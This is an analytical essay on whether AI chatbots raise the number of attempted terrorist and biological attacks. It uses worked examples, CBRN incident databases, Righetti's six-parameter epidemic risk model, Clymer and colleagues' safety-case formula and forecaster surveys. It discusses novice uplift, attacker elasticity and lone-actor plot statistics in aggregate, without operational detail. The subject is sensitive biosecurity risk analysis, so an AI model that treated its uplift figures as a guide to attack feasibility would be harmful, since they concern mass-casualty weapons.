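The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a region that would have 100 attempted attacks a year without AI. It assumes that every potential attacker who uses chatbots would use one to prepare an attack. In the middle two columns, chatbots have no effect on who attempts an attack. In the last two, using a chatbot makes a potential attacker 1.5 times as likely to attempt one.

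| Potential attackers who use chatbots | AI-related attempts (no effect) | All attempts (no effect) | AI-related attempts (1.5 times as likely) | All attempts (1.5 times as likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 100 | 30 | 110 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 75 | 125 |
| 80% | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |

As chatbot use rises from 20% to 80%, AI-related attempts become four times as common whether or not AI affects anyone's decision. Only the total differs between the two cases, rising by about a quarter, from 110 to 140, if AI does affect decisions. With a tenth as many plots, the total would rise from 11 to 14. A yearly count that small often varies by three in either direction by chance, and a war or an election could change it much more.

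Changes in reporting will also push up the AI-related figure. Investigators now know to look for chat logs, and journalists know readers are interested in them, so a detail that nobody would have recorded in 2023 may now be the headline. Extremist groups are also promoting AI tools. In June 2025 the Islamic State's Afghan branch told its followers that using AI was a religious duty, though it soon withdrew that claim as a mistake, as Broekaert and Clarke describe.

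Dass expects AI to be involved in many more attacks but does not expect it to cause many more. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI "causally creating more terrorists". She thinks it can shorten a person's path to violence by confirming their grievances. That would be difficult to see in an annual count, because an attack that happens this year instead of next year raises this year's figure by one and lowers next year's by one.

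Because attacks are rare, AI companies could instead study what users do after asking a chatbot about violence. Models sometimes refuse such a request and sometimes answer a very similar one, partly by chance. With strict privacy protections, independent researchers could compare how often users who were refused and users who got an answer dropped the subject, came back to it the following week, or began asking where to buy things. Most of these people would never have attacked anyone, and some refused users would have gone to another chatbot. But the comparison would include people who thought about an attack and stopped, whom court records leave out.

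## How far strong barriers offset a larger number of attempts

Case files can't show how many new attackers AI has created, but we can calculate how much difference a given number would make and how much stronger the barriers would have to be to offset it. The following examples use invented numbers.

Suppose five people a year attempt a type of attack and each has a 1% chance of success. That gives 0.05 expected successes a year, or one every 20 years. If ten times as many people try and the success rate stays at 1%, expected successes rise to 0.5 a year, or one every two years. To bring them back to 0.05, the success rate would have to fall tenfold, to 0.1%.

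An average of one success every 20 years does not mean a 50% chance of one in any ten years, because some decades would have two or more. If successes happen independently of each other, the chance of at least one in ten years is

*1 − exp(−10 × expected successes per year)*

where exp(−x) is the chance of having none when the average is x.

| Attempts per year | Success rate | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
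|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 39% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.00005 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.0005 | 0.5% |

Ten times as many attempts bring ten times as many expected successes, whatever the success rate. Very strong barriers, as in the last two rows, keep the rise small in absolute terms. A rise in the chance of a success from 0.05% to 0.5% per decade hardly matters if a success would kill ten people, but if it would kill a million, expected deaths per decade go from 500 to 5,000.

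The 1% success rate already reflects the existing barriers, so sceptics can't count them again as a reason why extra attempts would produce no extra successes. That would happen only if the barriers got stronger as attempts rose, or if they stopped every newcomer. They probably do stop newcomers more often than they stop the people who were already trying.

### Less able newcomers

Suppose the original five attackers keep their 1% chance, while each of 45 less skilled newcomers has only a 0.05% chance. Expected successes per year are then

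*5 × 1% + 45 × 0.05% = 0.0725*

Attempts have risen tenfold, but expected successes have risen by only 45%, and the chance of at least one success in ten years has gone from 39% to 52%. The average success rate has fallen nearly sevenfold, to 0.145%, so tracking only that rate would make the problem appear to be shrinking.

The newcomers' lack of skill makes the increase in successful attacks smaller but can't turn it into a decrease. Even if none of the 45 newcomers could succeed, the original five would still produce 0.05 successes a year. The total would fall only if the newcomers made success harder for the original five, for example if a run of clumsy plots led suppliers to check their customers more carefully. If the newcomers took up police time instead, the original five might succeed more often.

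Newcomers could also double the total without being very good: the 45 would need a success rate of only 0.11%, about a ninth of the original attackers' rate. Some of them may be as capable as anyone. In the rational-choice formula, a skilled person won't attempt an attack if success isn't worth much to them, so a fall in the effort required could bring in trained biologists with weaker grudges as well as highly motivated novices.

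### A barrier that stops every novice

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but novices may all face the same obstacle. If one of them can't get past it, perhaps none can.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that some step is beyond every novice, and a 10% chance that novices can get past it, in which case each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.05%, so 45 novice attempts a year still give 0.0225 expected successes a year. But the chance that at least one novice succeeds within ten years is about 9%, compared with about 20% if each attempt independently had a 0.05% chance.

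| Novice attempts per year | Each attempt independent | Shared barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20% | 9% |
| 450 | 89% | 10% |
| 4,500 | almost 100% | 10% |

With the shared barrier, the chance that any novice succeeds can't rise above 10%, however many attempts there are. This is the sceptics' best case, because extra attempts eventually add almost nothing to that chance. But the expected number of successes is the same in both columns. If the barrier is passable, 450 attempts a year would lead to more than two successes a year on average.

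Failed attempts are evidence about whether novices can pass the barrier at all. If 45 novices tried and failed each year for ten years, the estimated chance that the barrier is passable should drop from 10% to about 1%. After only 20 failures, it would still be about 9%. There have been so few known attempts with biological weapons that the lack of successes is only weak evidence that novices could never succeed.

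Many of the specialists Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step would block every attempt. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. If four independent layers each let through 30% of attempts, 0.8% get through all four. Removing one layer raises that to 2.7%, and removing two raises it to 9%.

The Active Site trial also suggests that basic laboratory skill is not an absolute barrier, since nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks. But the novices worked with a harmless virus in a laboratory equipped for them, so other barriers could still stop every novice who tried to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues found that, among novices who had only the internet, those who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. A larger group of novices will include more high scorers.

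AI can itself create a shared barrier. In the trial, the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and everyone who relies on the same few models may get stuck at the same point. But a company can remove that barrier for all of them as soon as it releases a better model, so a long record of novices failing with old models is weak evidence about how novices will do with new ones.

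Better advice on one step raises the overall success rate only if people can complete the other steps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to over 17%. (The fourfold improvement usually quoted from this study is an odds ratio.) If solving problems like these were one of several independent steps in an attack, such a gain would more than triple the attack's success rate, but it would add nothing if a later laboratory step stopped everyone.

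### Barriers that people can see

So far the number of attempts has been a given. In practice it probably depends on how likely people think they are to succeed, and the elasticity of attempts, *e*, measures how strongly. If the expected success rate rises by a factor *u*, attempts rise by a factor of *u* to the power *e*. If the true success rate has risen by the same factor, the number of successes is multiplied by

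*u × u^e = u^(1 + e)*

The same formula works for a barrier that lowers the success rate, provided that people know about it.

| Elasticity | Effect on successes if AI doubles the success rate | Effect on successes if a barrier cuts the success rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as many | one tenth as many |
| 0.5 | 2.8 times as many | about one thirtieth as many |
| 1 | 4 times as many | one hundredth as many |

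The row for zero elasticity also describes a hidden barrier, one that would-be attackers don't know about. It makes attempts fail but doesn't discourage anyone from trying. A visible barrier also discourages people from trying, so it can be weaker and have the same effect. To cancel a tenfold rise in attempts, a hidden barrier has to cut the success rate tenfold, while a visible one has to cut it only about threefold if the elasticity is 1.

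The success rate people expect can also change separately from the true rate. If the true rate changes by a factor *u* and the expected rate by a factor *b*, the number of successes changes by a factor of *u* × *b^e*. With an elasticity *e* of 0.5, a chatbot that quadrupled the expected rate without improving anyone's chances would double the number of attempts. Successes would also double if the newcomers were as able as everyone else.

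The visible barrier in the bottom row of the table cuts successes to a hundredth, because it reduces both the number of attempts and each attempt's chance of success to a tenth. If chatbots convinced people that the barrier no longer mattered, attempts would return to the level expected without the barrier and successes would rise tenfold, even though the barrier would still stop the same share of attempts.

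Nobody has measured the elasticity of attempts for weapons. Righetti suggests that future risk models could formally link people's chance of success to how likely they are to try. He assumes that people with doctorates in laboratory biology are 20 times as likely to succeed as science graduates and ten times as likely to try. This would imply an elasticity of about 0.8 if nothing else separated the groups, but they differ in many other ways. Biologists, for instance, are more aware that such weapons are possible. His assumptions are also judgements rather than observations.

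History gives some reason to expect a low figure. According to Binder, the number of ideologically motivated CBRN events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Over the same period, the internet made technical information much easier to find. If people had come to see these weapons as easier to make, and that perception strongly affected the number of attempts, we would expect a rise. But policing also changed a great deal after the 2001 attacks, and nobody knows whether potential attackers did come to see the weapons as easier to make.

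The elasticity is also unlikely to stay the same for large changes. Once everyone with a strong motive has started, making an attack look even easier can add only people with weaker motives, if it adds anyone.

### Counting real attempts

Five attempts a year is a plausible order of magnitude for these weapons. Righetti counts 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon in START's database, which begins in 1990, or about 17 a year worldwide. Of the 581 attempts, 263 (45%) succeeded. The success rate was lower for individuals (21 of 82, or 26%), for biological agents (26 of 130, or 20%) and for individuals seeking biological agents (10 of 48, or 21%). Those 48 attempts amount to about one and a half a year, and only 13 of them involved something other than a toxin.

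In these figures, success means acquiring an agent, not carrying out an attack. In their War on the Rocks article, START's researchers used "possession" for cases in which people acquired an agent and never used it. Many of those who do use one fail to kill anybody. Binder's count of attacks in which the agent is known to have killed someone, 65, is about a quarter of Righetti's count of acquisitions. The 21% is even further from a novice's chance of starting an epidemic, since most of the 48 sought toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

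The number of attempts is less certain still. Righetti expects databases like this one to over-represent people who obtained a weapon, because they are easier to notice than people who tried and failed. In late 2024 START counted 308 failed or abandoned plots and 283 attacks, which are surprisingly close numbers given how difficult these attacks are. In only 32 of the 593 events in Binder's report are the plotters known to have given up. If Righetti's estimates of persistence are even roughly right, giving up should be the most common outcome, and START has missed most of the people who gave up.

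START may also miss foiled plots, because American state and local police are not required to report them nationally and may prefer not to publicise them.

The gap may be especially large for ricin. Righetti's eight or so public incidents in the United States this century come to about 0.3 a year. The specialists who thought that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin gave a figure over 30 times higher, though some of those people may never have made an attempt. But eight may be too low even for public cases. START has a separate database of 71 crimes without an ideological motive, mainly from 2014 to 2023. Binder's percentages imply that about 20 of the 71 involved ricin, and 44 of the 71 took place in the United States.

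Suppose the database records every time an individual acquired a biological agent but only one in 30 attempts. The 48 attempts would become 1,440 and the success rate would fall from 21% to 0.7%, but the number of acquisitions would still be ten. The missing failures therefore don't affect a forecast that projects past successes forward. But multiplying the recorded attempts by a success rate from another source, such as a laboratory trial, would give a result 30 times too low. If many people who intend to attack are unrecorded, there would also be more room for attempts to rise.

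Attacks also cluster in time. Most of the peaks in Binder's data come from a few organisations: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of the attacks happened during an insurgency. The ten-year percentages given earlier are only a rough guide because they rely on successes being independent. For the same average number of attacks, clustering makes a decade without any more likely, but it also means more attacks in the bad decades.

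This evidence cannot yet show how AI has affected the number of attempts. START's public search page, *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, lists its last update as 31 December 2024, and most of the plots known to involve chatbots came later.

### Many novices or a few experts

Most of the extra attempts would come from novices, because there are so few experts. How much these attempts matter therefore depends on whether many weak attackers are more dangerous than a few capable ones, which is an older dispute.

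*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of the limits of technology, and that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. It therefore favours measures against attackers with few resources, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and better safeguards on AI.

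Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models an attack as a series of steps that an attacker has to get through. A few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak, and more powerful actors have a better chance at each step. In this model, if an attack does happen, a powerful actor is probably responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become more likely to be responsible.

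In a simplified example with invented numbers, one expert and 100 novices each attempt an attack. The expert has an 80% chance of getting through each step, and each novice has a 30% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes from one expert | Expected successes from 100 novices |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.7 |

The expert's advantage multiplies with every step, while the novices still outnumber the expert 100 to 1. The expert is therefore the main danger in an attack with seven steps, but the novices are in one with three. A single very hard step can make the expert the main danger even in the shorter attack. If half of experts but only one novice in 1,000 can complete one of the three steps, the expert's figure is 0.32 and the novices' is 0.009.

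Montague (2023) describes Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion differently, saying that weak actors make up most of the danger because there are so many of them. But Montague also notes their caveat that a single step much harder than the others might overturn this conclusion. So both sides of the dispute can accept the same model and disagree about how many steps there are and how hard the hardest one is.

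How far strong barriers offset a larger number of attempts probably depends on the weapon. START's records of individuals include 12 people whose plots each killed at least five others, 203 in total. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Simple poisons involve few steps, and people without much training have killed with them. By contrast, Binder found that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people in its records, but the pattern is what the model would predict.

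Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since argued that AI companies focus too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". According to Mauroni in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they think this leaves the threat from states and terrorist groups badly under-examined. Organisations can hire people with the skills they lack, as al-Qaeda tried to do, so a series of difficult steps hinders them less than it hinders someone working alone.

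The balance may also change as AI improves. Imagine a trained biologist who has an 80% chance of completing each of six steps but doesn't know how to do the seventh. If a model supplies the answer, the biologist's chance of success rises from zero to 26%. For a novice with the same gap and a 30% chance at each of the other steps, it would rise from zero to 0.07%, and the expected number of successes among 100 such novices would be only 0.07. Early improvements would therefore mainly help people who were nearly able to succeed, and the number of novices would start to matter only once AI had made most of the steps easier. A laboratory trial that recruits only novices, as Active Site's did, would miss the early gains among more skilled people.

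## How published risk models treat the number of attempts

Researchers have tried to estimate the risk of a biological attack by multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate. They have some evidence from laboratory trials and surveys about who could succeed, but much less about how many people would try. Righetti assumes that much better AI would double the attempt rate of everyone except biologists with doctorates. Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed. Forecasters have mostly given one figure for the overall risk, without separating out the number of attempts.

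### Six parameters and three groups of people

Righetti's model is much the most detailed. It covers one kind of attack, in which a single person or a group of up to five, acting without orders from any organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups, anthrax and chemical weapons. He multiplies six parameters:

*expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

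A is the number of people who could afford the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered, and it already allows for how soon people give up. O is the share of those who could also get materials, avoid the police and overcome other obstacles outside the laboratory. R, which he calls the radicalization rate, is the share of people who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to turn a virus into a weapon, so it is an attempt rate. He puts E, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, at 20%, and D, the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, at 2.5 million.

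He estimates the first four parameters separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in STEM fields, and everyone else. These are his central values. A figure after an arrow is his estimate for a future in which AI helps a great deal.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
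| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would succeed outside the laboratory (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's summary table, the source of these values, labels O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but his text defines it as the share who succeed. The text must be right, because he reports that 89,000 people could carry out an attack today. Treating O as a success rate gives about 153,000, which is still too high but much closer than the roughly 277,000 from treating it as a failure rate.

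### Where the attempt rate comes from

Cybercrime attempts are common enough for modellers to count, but Righetti had to estimate R for an attack that nobody has carried out. He looked for comparable behaviour and worked out its yearly rate per million people.

He began with START's records, which contain 13 cases since 1993 of individuals seeking a biological agent other than a toxin. He assumed that half of them had a degree, which gives six or seven cases among about 21 million science graduates over 30 years, or 0.01 cases per million graduates a year. Few of these people wanted to start an epidemic, which would make the figure too high, but START probably missed many others, which would make it too low. He assumed that the two errors roughly cancel.

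He also estimated a rate from plots to assassinate American presidents, of which Wikipedia lists 32 since the Second World War. His main text gives the rate as 32 per 400 million people a year, or roughly 0.1 per million, but his appendix gives one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million. The appendix is right, because about 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years make 14 billion years of adult life, and 32 plots in 14 billion years is about one per 430 million. The main text therefore overstates the rate more than thirtyfold.

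In another method, he guessed from the size of online communities that about 450,000 Americans hold views, such as a hatred of humanity, whose extreme versions could justify starting an epidemic. He then applied the rate at which other kinds of extremists turn violent, which gives about one American attempt every ten years, or 0.0005 per million. He treats this as a minimum because many attackers have no worked-out ideology.

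For science graduates he settled on 0.03 per million, with a plausible range from 0.003 to 0.3. That looks high beside some of his own comparisons. By his figures, the United States has about one public mass shooting a year for every 66 million adults, or 0.015 per million. The model therefore has science graduates starting work on epidemic weapons twice as often as American adults carry out public mass shootings. Yet he writes that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. The comparison is a little unfair, because a shooting is recorded only if someone carries it out, whereas R includes people who work in secret for five weeks and give up. But there would have to be a lot of these people to explain the gap. His appendix ends with an estimate of one person in a billion each year (0.001 per million), a thirtieth of the value in the model.

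The figure for biology PhDs matters most today, because they account for about 70% of the baseline risk. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million, about the same as his rate for airline pilots deliberately trying to crash their planes. He gives biologists a higher rate than other people because they know more about such weapons and have better reason to expect success. There is very little direct evidence. Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, was a biologist, but anthrax does not cause epidemics.

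Righetti also drew on a large survey that asked specialists and superforecasters what proportion of experts and non-experts would spend a month trying to make an epidemic weapon in 2026. The typical answers were about 10 per million for experts and 0.1 per million for non-experts. Two people said one in a thousand. He thought some of the answers absurd and treated the survey as an upper limit, which seems sensible. Combined with his other values, 10 per million would mean a 4% chance each year that a biology PhD starts an epidemic. Yet the specialists in the same survey put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic from any source at 0.3%, though they were judging a larger epidemic, with at least 100,000 deaths.

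Six specialists and five superforecasters then reviewed the model, and he asked them to spend about five hours on their own estimates. Four of the 11 thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, and two argued the opposite. One expected the experience of COVID-19 to put people off biological weapons. The median superforecaster's range for science graduates was about three times as high as his. The reviewers' median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic was 0.1%, close to his 0.15%. They had seen his reasoning and numbers before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

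### More success, and twice as many attempts

The AI scenario assumes that two tests have shown a model to be dangerous. In the first, a controlled trial, the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza within three months was ten percentage points higher with access to AI. In the second, a panel of national security judges rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. In a real trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 fell far short of the assumed laboratory result.

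Righetti therefore raises the chance of laboratory success from 1% to 11% for science graduates, doubles it for biologists, and multiplies it by ten for everyone else. He leaves O unchanged, reasoning that AI would help people with the practical obstacles but that the people who reached them would be less capable than before.

None of this requires a change in the number of attempts, and his overview of the model doesn't link either test to R. He introduces the change in a footnote, reasoning that more people might be willing to try if they know AI greatly improves their chances. He doubles R for science graduates and for everyone else, but keeps it the same for biologists. He offers no evidence for doubling it, and probably none was available.

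His published estimate of the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. He does not say how much of the rise comes from extra attempts, but multiplying the central values in his summary table gives an answer.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| More attempts only | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Higher success only | 0.24% | 0.44% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
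| Both | 0.24% | 0.88% | 0.27% | 1.4% |

If AI only doubled the number of attempts by some people, without changing success rates, the risk would rise by about 0.05 percentage points. After success rates have gone up, the same doubling adds almost 0.6 points. These people account for less than a third of the risk at baseline, because so few of them could succeed, but for most of it in the AI scenario. Without the assumption in the footnote, the final risk would be about 40% lower.

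These totals are a little higher than Righetti's, partly because he calculated his differently. He gave each parameter a range, drew 100,000 random combinations and reported the median result, which need not equal the product of the central values. Also, for people without a doctorate, O is 33% in his summary table but 26% in his detailed tables. With 26%, the four totals become 0.16%, 0.20%, 0.69% and 1.1%, and the lowest and highest are close to his medians.

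The median also somewhat understates the danger. His range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to nearly 13% a year. Because the range extends much further above the median than below it, the average is probably more than twice the median, and calculating expected deaths requires the average.

### How strongly attempts respond

The model implies three different elasticities of attempts with respect to the chance of success. A doubling of attempts in response to an elevenfold rise in success implies an elasticity of ln 2 ÷ ln 11, or about 0.3. For biologists, whose success rate doubles while their attempt rate stays the same, the elasticity is zero. The differences he assumes between biologists and science graduates imply an elasticity of about 0.8, if the two groups' attempt rates differ because their chances of success do.

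The next table shows how much the choice of elasticity matters. It uses the same central values with the higher success rates, keeps the number of attempts by biologists unchanged, as Righetti does, and applies each elasticity to the other two groups.

| Elasticity | Attempts by science graduates | Total annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 2 times as many | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 7 times as many | 4.1% |
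| 1 | 11 times as many | 6.4% |

The starting rate of attempts matters as much as how that rate responds to AI. If everyone except biologists attempted attacks at the one-in-a-billion rate from his appendix, the baseline risk would be 0.12%, hardly lower than before, because most of it comes from biologists. But the risk in the AI scenario would be only 0.3%, even with attempts doubled, because people who hardly ever try add little to the risk, however much AI improves their chances.

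Righetti ran the model with different values for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success to 10% kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million kept them below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths passed 100,000. He warns that a risk assessment that ignores this interaction may greatly underestimate the danger.

His reviewers disagreed about whether to change the attempt rate at all. One expected attempts to go up "across the board", with perhaps the biggest increase among science graduates. Another considered raising the numbers but decided that was "too speculative". Leaving a number unchanged assumes an elasticity of zero, which is just as speculative and less likely to be right. The reviewers' median for the AI scenario was 0.6% a year, six times their baseline.

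### People who try but could never succeed

Righetti first estimates how many people could make and release a virus, and then estimates R, the attempt rate among those people. This is a reasonable way to estimate successful attacks, but it leaves out attempts by people who wrongly believe they could succeed. If a chatbot wrongly convinced a million people that they could make a virus, the model's estimate would not change.

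If his attempt rates applied to everyone in the three groups, not just the capable, there would be about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide at baseline and 5.2 in the AI scenario. At baseline, only about one attempt in 300 would end with a released virus. START's records contain about 0.4 attempts a year by individuals seeking a biological agent other than a toxin, so the baseline of 2.6 is about six times what START has recorded. That gap is plausible because START misses most of the people who give up.

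The distinction could lead to errors when someone updates the model with new data. His comparisons with real plots count everyone who tried, capable or not. Suppose chatbots caused many hopeless attempts and the recorded number of plots tripled. Someone who updated R with the new count but didn't change L would triple the predicted risk, even though the number of capable attackers had stayed the same. Correcting the prediction would require lowering L, which nobody can measure among real attackers. A laboratory trial would not reveal the change either, because researchers choose the participants, whereas false confidence may attract people who are less able than average.

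### A model with a fixed number of attempts

Clymer and colleagues lay out a *safety case* for a company that wants to show its safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Their safety case covers only attempts by novices.

Their formula has the same basic form as Righetti's, with time added:

*risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

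Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t* is *p(t)*, and *f(t)* describes how common it is for attackers to spend that long. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. If P₁ is that average with the AI available and P₀ is the average without it, the risk that the AI adds is

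*a × D × (P₁ − P₀)*

AI changes *p(t)*, because people get further in the same time. Safeguards partly reverse this change, because people lose time dealing with them. The paper explicitly assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. The model also uses the same attackers' patience, *f(t)*, with and without AI.

With a fixed *a*, the formula leaves out attempts that happen only because of the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 attempts a year and AI raises the average chance of success from 1% to 2%. The formula gives 0.1 extra successes a year. If AI also raises the number of attempts to 15, the true increase is 0.2 (15 × 2% − 10 × 1%), which is twice the formula's estimate.

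The omission matters more when the safeguards work well. Suppose they bring the chance of success back to 1%. The formula then gives an added risk of zero, whatever the value of *a*. But if people have heard that AI makes the attack easy and 15 of them still try, there will be 0.15 successes a year instead of 0.1. Successful attacks would still rise by half, even if the company could show that its model gives attackers no practical help.

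Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a company can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk. For this assumption, choosing a large *a* is not enough. A larger *a* multiplies the difference between P₁ and P₀, and if the difference is zero, so is the product. A company would need one number of attempts for a world with its model and another for a world without it:

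*D × (a₁ × P₁ − a₀ × P₀)*

Holding *a* fixed can also understate how much a company's safeguards reduce risk. If people who expect to be refused or reported decide not to start, *a₁* will be lower than it would be for the same model without safeguards, but a fixed *a* leaves out this reduction.

The paper also includes a simulation of what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a company that can respond within one month has time to act. Clymer and colleagues assume that the failure does not change how often people begin attempts, but news of it might prompt some people to begin. Many new attempts would bring the risk to the limit sooner, though newcomers would also need time to make progress, so the one-month response might still be fast enough.

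### What forecasters expect

For his estimates, Righetti used a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports its results from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist thought there was a 0.3% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% when specialists were asked to assume that language models had reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

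The institute's later survey, which Parry and colleagues describe, collected estimates of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 before and after respondents learned the result of the Active Site trial. The median estimate beforehand was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that AI had not helped, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

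Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. This would be a big change from 2025, though in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* AI had already roughly quadrupled novices' performance on one test of knowledge about pathogens. With this fivefold improvement in the laboratory, the median forecast of an outbreak slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of all novices succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

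Five times the success would bring only about twice the risk because the question covered every human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents and attacks by states, and AI for novices would not change most of those. If novices accounted for a third of the original 0.3% and their number of attempts stayed the same, a fivefold rise in their success would take the total to 0.7%. If novices accounted for only 15% and their attempts also doubled, the total would again be 0.7%. The forecast is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show whether forecasters expected more people to try.

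A future survey could find this out by asking for three numbers: how many novices will make a serious attempt in a given year, how many would if a trial had found a fivefold improvement, and how many would if the news had reported that improvement but the trial had found none. The last answer would show how much forecasters think belief matters apart from ability. People would find these questions hard. The strange answers about attempt rates in the 2025 survey suggest that researchers should show respondents the overall risk their figures imply and let them revise.

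### How companies define unacceptable risk

AI companies publish policies on when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The definition gives the size of the harm but not how likely or frequent it must be.

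Righetti applies the definition to expected deaths per year, so both the likelihood of an attack and the number of people who try matter. If it refers to a single event instead, every epidemic in his model would qualify, however improbable. His AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so he concludes that it meets the definition. With the much lower attempt rate from his appendix, the central values give roughly 4,000 extra deaths a year. That is still thousands of people, so his conclusion about this definition would hold even if his attempt rate were much too high.

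Anthropic's reason for adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 was also about ability. The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training. This kind of test measures how much a model would help someone who is already trying. Two models that gave the same help would be classified the same way, even if one model's reputation led ten times as many people to try.

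Companies have a good reason to write their policies this way, since they can test what a model does for a user but not how many people will want to misuse it. Governments sometimes do estimate likelihood. Britain's National Risk Register plots each threat on a grid by how likely and how damaging it is, and Righetti plots his scenarios on the same grid. Clymer and colleagues propose that companies turn their descriptive risk levels into numbers, such as a maximum number of expected deaths a year. To check a model against such a limit, a company would have to write down how many attempts it expects, which would at least let outsiders dispute the figure.

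## What happens when the extra attempts fail

A failed attempt still affects what happens next, even though a risk model stops counting it. Someone who spends six months on a weapon that never works can't use that time for a simpler attack, and may be caught in the meantime. Other people may hear about the failure and lose interest, or learn from it.

### A gunman who tries to make a poison

AI may save several lives if it wrongly convinces a man who was going to shoot strangers that he can make a poison instead. A safeguard that steered him away from the poison could even do harm if it led him to return to his plan to shoot people.

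European records give this argument some support. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) covers 98 plots from 30 countries between 2000 and 2014, mostly by individuals and a few by pairs or trios. For each weapon, it reports the share of plots that became attacks and the number of deaths per attack. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of deaths per plot.

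| Weapon | Plots that became attacks | Deaths per attack | Deaths per plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 100% | 6.65 | 6.65 |
| Knives and other blades | 92% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Explosives | 45% | 0.57 | 0.26 |

Without Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, the average for firearms would be about four and the average for explosives would be close to zero, because his bomb caused nearly all the deaths from explosives. Plotters who chose explosives over guns usually killed far fewer people, and often nobody.

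Twenty-one of these plotters had downloaded training manuals, most of which explained how to make bombs. Ten of them carried out bombings, but only Breivik's directly killed anyone, so Ellis and colleagues questioned how accurate the manuals were. The manuals may have saved lives if they led some plotters to use bombs instead of guns.

American attackers moved in the opposite direction. *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) found that lone attackers' bombs killed or injured 234 people between 1940 and 2000, but only six between 2001 and 2013. It suggests that stricter controls on bomb-making materials after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing may explain the fall. Attackers increasingly used guns, and deaths per attack rose from about 0.6 to 1.2. Looser gun laws may have contributed to that rise, so the controls on bomb materials did not necessarily cause it.

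The number of lives a diversion saves depends on what the person would otherwise have done. In Great Britain, lone actors killed two people over the 15 years, neither with a gun, so diverting a typical British plotter from a knife to a poison would have saved very few lives.

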